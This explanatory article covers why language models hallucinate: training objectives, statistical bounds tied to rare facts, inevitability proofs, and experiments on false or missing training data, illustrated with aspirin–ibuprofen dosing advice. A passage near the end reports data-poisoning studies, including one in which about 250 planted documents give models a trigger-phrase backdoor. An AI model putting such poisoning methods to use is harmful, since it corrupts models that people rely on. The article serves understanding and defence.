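# How Training Data and Rules Determine the Accuracy of Generative AI, and Why Errors Limit Its Use Where Safety Is at Stake

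## What counts as an inaccurate answer, and how is a generative model made?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. The programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are large language models. They write a reply one word, or fragment of a word, at a time, following statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of text. Their replies are nearly always fluent, but some contain falsehoods and some leave out the one fact the person needed. Often the wording gives no sign of these errors. How often they occur depends on the data, rewards and written rules used to make the model.

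A person who takes a low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published two answers. Its paper for professionals, *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006), explains that both drugs bind to nearby sites on the same enzyme in blood platelets. Aspirin disables the enzyme permanently, while ibuprofen does so only for a while. If ibuprofen binds first, it blocks the aspirin, and some of the aspirin has left the body by the time the ibuprofen detaches. The paper advises taking 400 mg of ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after ordinary aspirin or at least 8 hours before it. For coated aspirin, which the body absorbs later, the FDA found too little data to make a recommendation. Its much shorter page for the public, *Information about Taking Ibuprofen and Aspirin Together*,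 tells readers that they may use both and should ask their doctor about the timing.

So the right answer is "yes, but", with a condition attached and a gap in the evidence.

### From a body of text to an answer

Making a model begins with pretraining. Developers gather a very large collection of text and train the model to predict each word from the words before it. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give the standard measure of error for a text of words x₁ to xₙ as −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). This takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and adds these up over the text. Suppose the text is the FDA's paper and the model has reached "ibuprofen at least 30 minutes". If it gives the next word, "after", a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that word is about 0.69.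 At 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.11. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the total.

That procedure does not check whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Unless the developers have filtered it out, a forum post telling readers to swallow both tablets together trains the model in the same way as the FDA's paper. Even if the text contained no errors, the model would still produce some false statements, for statistical reasons.

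The next-word predictor can continue a text by running repeatedly on its own output, and developers call this a base model. Given the aspirin question, it might produce an answer or three more questions from the same imaginary forum. The program usually picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability, so a second run can differ from the first. When "after" has a probability of 0.9, about one run in ten will continue with something else. That could be "before", which reads just as well but reverses the advice.

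Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. First, people write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human raters who compare answers or, for tasks such as arithmetic, from a program that checks the result. A rater might choose between "Yes, that's fine" and "Usually, but the timing matters; is your aspirin coated?", and that choice becomes part of what the model learns.

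The large developers also publish written rules in a behaviour policy, a document describing how they want their models to act. OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One of these is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

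Developers have to convert such a document into training material, because a model does not consult it like a manual. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the company's 2023 method. First the model learned to criticise and revise its own replies using the written principles. Then a model compared pairs of replies against those principles, and its choices served as the reward. By the time of *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic was also using Claude to write synthetic conversations and to rank possible responses for training later versions. Some of the content can be lost in this conversion, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

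When a person types a question, the model receives other text along with it. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. A pharmacy chain might write "always ask which other medicines the customer takes". System prompts can also contain facts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of one for Claude Opus 5 that includes events from after the model's training data ended, such as a suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic publishes its core prompts, but Willison concluded from a conversation with Claude that further blocks follow them, including some on web search and citation. His evidence is Claude's own description of its instructions, which is only suggestive. For cases where instructions conflict, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command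 that runs through the Spec itself, OpenAI, developers and users.

Last, the system may use retrieval, in which it looks up documents, perhaps the FDA's consumer page, and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them. The system prompt and the retrieved page are both further text for the model to continue. They shift the probabilities of the next words without guaranteeing any of them, and they don't change the model's internal numbers.

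Data therefore enter at every stage, as pretraining text, post-training examples and ratings, facts in the system prompt, and retrieved documents. Rules about how to answer enter only through post-training and the system prompt. Pretraining has no such rules, apart from the developers' choice of what text to include.

### Ways for an answer to be wrong

If the chatbot replies that ibuprofen has no effect on aspirin, it has made a false statement about the world, which anyone can disprove with the FDA's paper.

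Misrepresenting a source is a separate error. Suppose a chatbot retrieves the FDA's consumer page and answers that, according to the page, ibuprofen should be taken 30 minutes after aspirin. The advice is sound for ordinary aspirin, but the page gives no times. Conversely, a model can summarise an outdated leaflet faithfully and repeat its mistake.

An answer can also contain an error of omission, which means it leaves out something needed. The FDA's page says of aspirin and ibuprofen, "It is all right to use them together", and then advises asking about timing. A reply that gives only the quoted sentence omits that advice. Such errors are hard to count because a checker who reads the reply sentence by sentence will find nothing false in it. An error of commission is recommending something inappropriate, such as taking the ibuprofen just before the morning aspirin.

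An answer can be correct and still be defective. "Leave eight hours between the ibuprofen and your next aspirin" is right for a single 400 mg dose of ibuprofen and ordinary aspirin. But if the same model would have written "four" or "twelve" on another try, it was right by luck, and its unqualified wording hides that. An answer can also claim more than the evidence supports. The FDA's paper reports an effect on platelets in laboratory measurements and notes that no trial had tested how the combination affects the risk of heart attack. A chatbot that presents the danger to the heart as established overstates this evidence, even if a trial later confirms the danger.

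Some of this is usually called "hallucination", meaning a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in the source supplied to it. By that definition, the false claim and the invented attribution are hallucinations, but the omission and the lucky guess are not. Usage varies a good deal. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe how the term broadened from content that a source document does not support, as in a bad summary, to factual error in general. They object that it lumps together misreading a fact, misremembering an earlier decision and trusting misinformation, which need different remedies. The earlier *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the single term but requiring anyone who uses it to name the "world" they are checking against. In the aspirin case, the 30-minute advice is a hallucination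 if the reference is the retrieved page, but not if the reference is pharmacology.

The main alternative to "hallucination" is "confabulation". In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, while confabulation is the unwitting filling of a gap in memory, so "confabulation" arguably describes these errors better. The National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) treats the two as synonyms. Others use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it to mean an arbitrary answer, produced without sufficient knowledge, that may change from one attempt to the next. For example, OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for a researcher's birthday. The narrower sense is useful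 because repeating a question can expose arbitrary answers but not falsehoods that the model gives every time.

### Admitting ignorance

A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another an investment fund, and the third "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falehood, but it would be useless. Abstention can cover only part of a question. The FDA, for example, gives definite times for ordinary aspirin but abstains on coated aspirin.

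To abstain when it should, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains calibration using weather forecasting.

In that introduction's example, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of such days. Likewise, 80 per cent of the answers that a well-calibrated chatbot gives with 80 per cent confidence are right.

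Calibration alone is not much use. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide whether to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasts also have to distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a chatbot has to show more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Most chatbots express confidence through ordinary words like "certainly" and "probably". If a chatbot uses "certainly" for both solid answers and guesses, the word doesn't help users tell them apart.

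### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Reliability means being right consistently, across different wordings and on different occasions, with a warning when an answer is uncertain. Two chatbots could each get 90 per cent of a hundred medication questions right but fail in different ways. One always fails the same ten, all about coated tablets. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any question each time someone asks it. A pharmacist could warn people not to use the first for coated tablets, but could give no such warning about the second.

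*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure that distinguishes the two chatbots. For each question, it takes p, the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and computes (2p − 1)², then averages the results over all questions. The first chatbot scores 1 because its p is always 1 or 0, while the second scores 0.64 because its p is 0.9 on every question. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, so the measure can supplement accuracy but not replace it. To measure the effect of rewording, the paper divides a system's accuracy on paraphrased requests by its accuracy on the originals. Someone who types "Advil with baby aspirin" should get the same advice as someone who types "ibuprofen with 81 mg aspirin".

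Rabanser and colleagues also score the severity of failures, but keep that score out of their overall average. Otherwise, a system that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would look excellent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Most of their failures are harmless, but a few are disastrous. These measures were designed for agents, and the severity measure applies less well to advice than the others do, because the harm from a bad answer depends on whether the person acts on it.

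### Who is asking, and what is at stake

A safety-critical setting is a use in which a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious illness. Familiar examples from engineering are aviation, nuclear power and car-making. Whether a general chatbot is being used in such a setting depends on the request, and can change within a single conversation if a user asks for a birthday poem and then asks about heart medicine. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing an invented acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift, which could do a great deal.

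A consumer-facing tool is used directly by members of the public, without a professional reviewing its output before they decide what to do. The chatbot in the aspirin example is consumer-facing, but a program that used the same model to draft the answer for a pharmacist to review would not be.

The difference matters because a pharmacist is better able to catch a bad answer than a layperson. A pharmacist who reads "take the ibuprofen 30 minutes before the aspirin" has a fair chance of noticing that the order is backwards, and can look it up if in doubt. The person with the sore back sees a clear instruction with a number in it, and would have to find someone else to ask in order to check it. The National Academy of Medicine warns that users unaware of the problem may take seemingly accurate output at face value. Omissions are even harder for a layperson to notice. Someone who may not know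 that aspirin comes coated and uncoated won't mention the coating, or notice that the answer didn't ask about it. Professional review can also fail, since a busy pharmacist may approve a plausible draft without checking it.

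## Why does a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. They compare writing true statements with recognising them, and show that a model that fits its training text well will write falsehoods at a rate tied to how often it misjudges whether a statement is true.

The proof can't cover every conceivable model, because some never err. The model that always answers "I don't know" is one, and OpenAI mentions another that only recites passages from an error-free text. A complete argument must therefore include a reason why pretraining doesn't produce such models.

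### From writing to recognising

A finite set of plausible statements divides into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a probability distribution p, which gives zero probability to every statement in E. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is how often the model's output is false.

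Now set a recognition test. Half the items are true statements drawn from p, half are errors picked evenly from E, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and invalid otherwise. Write errᵢᵢᵥ for the share of labels that come out wrong. Theorem 1 is then:

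err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and it is usually tiny because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures how badly the model matches its training text at the threshold 1/|E|. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of true text that does.

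Suppose a language consists only of statements about the birthdays of 100 people, each mentioned equally often, and the training text covers 80 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, 364 per person. A well-fitted model gives each of the 80 birthdays in its text a probability of 0.01, which leaves 0.2 for the other 20 people. Nothing in the text favours one date over another for them, so the model spreads the 0.2 evenly over 7,300 statements, at about 0.0000274 each. The threshold is 1/36,400, or about 0.0000275, so all 7,300 fall just below it and are labelled "invalid", including the 20 that are true. True statements about those 20 people make up a tenth of the recognition test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.1. δ is zero because the model and the true text both place 0.8 of their probability on statements above the threshold. By the theorem, the error rate is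 at least 0.197, and the actual rate is 0.199.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are false statements to which the model gives too high a probability. Each appears in the recognition test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as often. Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements to which the model gives too low a probability. In the toy case these make up 20 per cent of the true text, so a model that matches its training text must also produce below-threshold statements about 20 per cent of the time. At most |V| of these statements are true, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements can fill very little of that output and the rest must be false.

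All this depends on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. They consider multiplying the probability of everything above the threshold by some factor, then rescaling so that the total is still 1. They show that δ equals the slope of the training loss when the factor is 1. If δ is not zero, changing the factor slightly would lower the loss, which is all that pretraining aims to do. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

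The two models that never err avoid falsehoods by predicting text badly, and both have a large δ. In the toy case, a model that only recites would put all its output above the threshold, where only 80 per cent of the true text lies. Its δ is therefore 0.2, which cancels the lower limit. It would also incur an infinite penalty in training, because it gives zero probability to true statements outside the text it recites. Kalai and colleagues note that δ is close to 1 for the "I don't know" model.

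In this argument, a model is "calibrated" if it writes a given kind of statement about as often as the training text contains it. This is narrower than a match between confidence and correctness. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" where the text would normally give a date is miscalibrated by this measure, even if the reply is honest. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in their sense.

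### Facts with no pattern

The theorem reduces the question of why models state falsehoods to which statements are hard to recognise as true. Correct spelling is easy to recognise because a few patterns cover nearly all of it. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will let it determine a pet's birthday from its photograph.

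Kalai and Vempala first analyzed this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that writes such posts using the same probabilities will mostly invent lunches. They proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Their version had no prompts and no option to abstain, and the later theorem adds both.

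The link between facts that appear once and facts the model gets wrong comes from a statistical idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose someone reads 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning that each concerns a person who comes up only once. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the other 999 never mention the person it concerns is 20 per cent. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so the chance that it concerns someone new is also about 20 per cent. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and the share of singletons is the Good–Turing estimate of it.

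For people missing from the training text, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. Kalai and colleagues prove this in their supplement. Training cannot depend on a birthday that the text never mentions, so the proof treats that birthday as if it were chosen at random after training. The model's labels are already fixed by then, so on average half the weight of the test items about that person is mislabeled. Theorem 1 doubles this half, which gives the whole missing mass.

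The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which for birthdays is 364. If 20 per cent of a billion birthday statements are singletons, the corrections are about half a percentage point each, and the model must be wrong at least 18.9 per cent of the time, less δ. With only a million statements, the correction that depends on N grows to nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8 per cent. The familiar summary, that 20 per cent singletons means at least 20 per cent hallucinations, is therefore an approximation suited to very large collections of text.

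Singletons indicate how much is missing from the text, but a model need not get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that recalls every birthday in its text, including those that appear once, and errs only on people whose birthdays the text never gives. Its error rate in the billion-statement example stays just under 20 per cent, so the lower limit is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve.

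Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. The model learns to give that answer about as often as the writers of the text did. But whether the writer of an obituary knew a date of birth is unrelated to whether the model's training data included it.

Country capitals are the opposite case, because nearly all of them appear many times in the training data. The singleton rate and the minimum error rate are therefore both close to zero. The theorem then allows almost any actual error rate, so we know only from observation that models rarely get capitals wrong. Medical facts probably fall all along this range. Standard doses recur in thousands of leaflets, while an interaction known from one case report might appear once or not at all.

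### What the theorem assumes

Several of the simplifications make the result conservative. The theorem assumes error-free text, and false statements in the data should raise the hallucination rate. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, so "4 July" can't also appear as "the fourth of July", and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations without that restriction. The version with prompts assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text, which the researchers admit is unrealistic, and they expect real error rates to be higher.

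The arbitrary-facts model, however, assumes that each answer is random and independent of every other, so nothing a language model has read helps it with a person it hasn't read about. Real facts are rarely so isolated. A language model can infer one twin's birthday from the other's, and a drug's side effects often resemble those of chemically similar drugs. Where such clues exist, the true minimum error rate could be lower than the singleton rate suggests.

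The theorem applies to calibrated models, and so mainly to base models before post-training, which is its largest restriction. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, an older model, on a multiple-choice exam. The model's probabilities matched its results closely after pretraining and noticeably less well after reinforcement learning. They read this as consistent with their theory, in which post-training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration. However, the exam measured a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem, so the results support the theory only loosely.

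### Patterns that a model represents badly

Some errors are not caused by missing facts. In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots of the time gave answers as high as 7. The rule for counting letters is simple, but letters are hard for a language model to count because it receives text as tokens, which are usually fragments of several letters.

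Kalai and colleagues' theorem also covers such cases. If even the best classifier that a type of model can provide makes many mistakes, every model of that type will write many errors. Their example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. When the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" are equally common, the model has only the words "out of" to go on, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

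Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder to explain. A paper's title usually appears on its authors' web pages, in CVs, in indexes and in other papers, so few titles should occur only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical necessity for models to invent titles. They suggest that the cause is limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to encode a great deal besides titles. If so, looking titles up in a database should help, even if the database is built only from the training text.

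*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) examined how much repetition a real model needs. It tested GPT-4.1 on computer science references, using a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in training data. Accuracy rose with citations, but the model reproduced references almost word for word only above roughly 1,000 citations. The output format did not allow the model to answer "I don't know", which probably inflated the number of invented references. Even so, 1,000 is far more than the two appearances that would exclude a fact from the singleton bound. That bound gives the errors that remain for a model with perfect memory, whereas real models memorize imperfectly.

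*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) shows that when a model has too little memory to store a list of random facts exactly, the most compact encoding gives some non-facts the same high confidence as the facts. Small Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, gave most non-facts low scores when trained on such lists, but scored some as high as real facts. One of these networks had about one parameter per fact. The overlap in scores grew as training put more weight on recalling every fact. Such errors are more troubling than the birthday guess, because a developer could use the guess's low probability as a warning.

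A model can also answer wrongly when it has the relevant fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many said to walk, presumably because text so often pairs short distances with walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, Gemini erred on 3.6 per cent, GPT on 8.8, Claude on 16.2 and DeepSeek on 36.4. On a separate set of 2,925 questions, models had to choose between two similar scientists after a decisive clue, and error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent. In many of these failures, the model had answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact by itself.

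These rates don't apply to ordinary use, since Hu and colleagues designed the questions to mislead. Their mathematical explanation, in which the more frequent association determines the answer, also assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result. But the finding that a model can pass the factual check and still fail the question adds to the singleton account. Adding the missing fact to the training text would not fix this type of error.

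### Experiments that vary repetition

If rare facts cause hallucinations, then changing how often facts repeat should change the hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, starting with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by repeating some records more than others. As the singleton rate rose, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

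Errors rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but the slope was half what a perfectly calibrated model would show. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, and because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, the result doesn't contradict it. However, the singleton rate alone is a poor predictor of the actual number of errors. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model's type and size and with the data, and they treat the theorem as a guide to what matters rather than a formula.

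They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, again varying how often each was repeated. More repetition led to faster learning and fewer hallucinations. Next they tried deliberately miscalibrating the models. In one run with T5-Small, they repeated a random 5 per cent of the biographies ten times late in training. Hallucinations fell by about 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, whereas it kept rising slowly without the extra repetition. The extra copies likely concentrate probability on well-learned facts, so the model makes fewer statements in areas where true and false ones look alike.

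The 40 per cent figure has attracted attention because developers routinely remove duplicates from training text, but it comes from the T5 design. In the two GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, and repetition early in training reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent. All four models are also tiny and old by current standards. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained with such repetition may keep bringing up the repeated facts, and that heavy duplication could harm tasks like arithmetic, which require learning a rule. The experiments are good evidence for the theory but provide little support for using the method in a medical chatbot.

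### Is hallucination inevitable?

Accounts of the same OpenAI research contradict each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reported that language models will always hallucinate. OpenAI's own summary lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can abstain. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucinations are inevitable.

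Some proofs do claim that hallucination is inevitable, but they come from the theory of computation and have little to do with singletons. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known one, using a technique called diagonalisation. It numbers all the models in some list and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the answer to question 10 must differ from the outputs of all of the first ten models, and the same pattern applies to every other question.

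The proof is correct, but the "truth" in it is a function built to make the models fail. It shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but not that a model must be wrong about birthdays, capitals or ibuprofen in this one. Later versions have the same feature. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) calls its constructed truth a "nemesis". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that every model, however large, will fail on some queries, but acknowledges that the argument needs a truth defined outside the set of models.

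Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't depend on an invented truth. One is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of steps required doubles with each extra letter, so a model with limited running time must fail once n is large. For n = 50 there are about a quadrillion strings. Their formal definition counts any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, even a sensible reply that the list is too long to print. In their discussion, they relax the definition and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their general theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge.

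They conclude, as a direct corollary, that nobody can use these models automatically for safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as databases or human control. That seems too quick, because the theorem establishes that errors exist somewhere among infinitely many questions, but a decision about safety depends on how often they occur among the questions people ask.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this reply precise. They first prove a slightly stronger version of the impossibility result, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model err on infinitely many questions. Then they prove that the probability of meeting such an error can still be made as small as one likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set can carry almost no probability. For instance, there are infinitely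 many possible questions longer than an encyclopedia, and nobody will type any of them. The second result depends heavily on having enough training data of good enough quality. The singleton bound applies when the data fall short, as they always do for obscure birthdays. So the reply shows that the diagonal argument does not explain the errors people see, but it does not show that those errors will go away.

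Abstention also has a drawback, which Imamura (2026) demonstrates for yes-or-no questions in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. No computer program that always gives some reply can say yes to every sentence that a standard formal system of arithmetic can prove and no to every sentence that the system can refute. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that have a definite, provable answer. This limit disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura notes that the result does not estimate how often a real chatbot errs.

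*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) summarises a related theorem by Bastounis and co-authors about systems that give the same correct answer however someone phrases the question. If such a system always answers, it will hallucinate infinitely often, even within basic arithmetic. The solution is again a function that outputs "I don't know" in the right places. The summary does not claim that current abstention methods provide such a function, or that current models are consistent enough for the theorem to apply.

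Results also depend on the task. In one branch of theory, an algorithm sees more and more valid sentences of an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. For a very broad class of languages, some algorithms make only finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this to a hierarchy in which some collections of languages can be generated only if the algorithm may keep making errors at some rate, and for at least one collection no algorithm can produce a single correct sentence. OpenAI's preprint notes that other work finds that, for many classes of language, a model that generalises beyond its text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

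There is little reason to think that errors about ordinary facts are inevitable. In the toy example, a program that gave the 80 birthdays in its text and abstained on the other 20 people would never be wrong, and it would lose only guesses. It would have to tell the two groups apart, but that need not take a powerful model. OpenAI points out that a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. At least some of the information needed for abstaining is often available, but pretraining does not teach the model to use it.

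## What do errors and gaps in the training data do to the answers?

Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes the training text contains no errors. Real training text comes largely from the public web, where some pages are wrong, some are out of date, and a growing number are written by other models. It also covers English far better than most other languages. The most informative experiments change one of these flaws, keep the rest of the training the same, and compare the answers.

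### False text

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a training set with medical misinformation, or about one word in every 100,000. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the *Nature Medicine* study, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not identify the corrupted ones.

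The 4.8 per cent came from prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient would get one. The failure of the benchmarks is more worrying. A medical exam covers the whole of medicine, so misinformation about a narrow subject may affect only a handful of its questions. The training set is also exposed to misinformation, since about 27 per cent of its medical concepts came from unmoderated web sources.

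Alber and colleagues got much better results by comparing what the model wrote with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. This check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. For every 100 harmful items in the test, it also flagged roughly 20 harmless ones, and false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in a service where harmful answers are rarer. The check screens the model's output but does not correct the training data.

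Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show more precisely why a general test can miss this kind of damage. They continued training eight models, with half a billion to 48 billion parameters, on two versions of the same text. One version gave certain countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France, in 1,000 statements per country. The other gave the right capital in the same places. After training on the false version, the models preferred the wrong capital on 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct questions. In a separate run with one 9-billion-parameter model, the false version lowered the score on MMLU, a general exam of 14,042 questions, by 4.39 points. The truthful version lowered it almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two could easily be chance.

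Asking directly about a suspect fact is a better test, but it also doesn't reliably show how an error will affect other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu had a fixed program choose a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions about groups of cards. Models that nearly always gave the false capital when asked directly led the program to it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthful controls did. Conversely, with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the right card to the false one. By analogy, a chatbot might correctly say that ibuprofen can interfere with aspirin and still draw up a dosing schedule that ignores that interaction.

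The same study used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales, when police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries and briefings, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Many of these answers repeated the claim without the inflated number, so a fact-checker looking for "183" would have missed the error. The sample is small, and the number of answers claiming arson arrests varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs.

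Larger training sets may not dilute the effect of false text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included a small number of documents intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest.

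This result concerns scale. The experiment did not measure factual accuracy, and its findings may not carry over to medical falsehoods. The phrase that triggered the planted behaviour appeared nowhere else in the training text, so nothing there contradicted that behaviour. A false claim about aspirin, however, competes with thousands of true ones, though a false claim about a rare disease might compete with far fewer.

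### Languages with little text

Missing text is harder to study than false text, because nobody can easily list what a collection leaves out. One way to study its effects is to compare languages, since the web contains far more English than Icelandic. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models Wikipedia passages and 1,000 test questions about them in each of four languages. A trained classifier then marked any words in the answers that the passage did not support.

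| Language | Answers with unsupported content, smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) | Same, four larger models (12 to 70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 1–3% |
| German | 17% | 4–6% |
| Danish | 52% | 8–13% |
| Icelandic | 60% | 18–27% |

The models were given the answer every time, so a lack of knowledge about the world does not explain these errors. The errors suggest that a model with little training in a language also reads and writes it less reliably. This matters for retrieval, which depends on the model using a supplied page faithfully. Larger models did much better in every language, but the best of them still had unsupported content in 18 per cent of its Icelandic answers.

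Some of the difference may come from the measurement. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier probably raises more false alarms in languages where its own training examples were noisier. Models also tend to split words from less common languages into more fragments, which gives the classifier more chances to flag something. These problems make the Icelandic figures uncertain, though only a great many false alarms could account for the whole gap with English.

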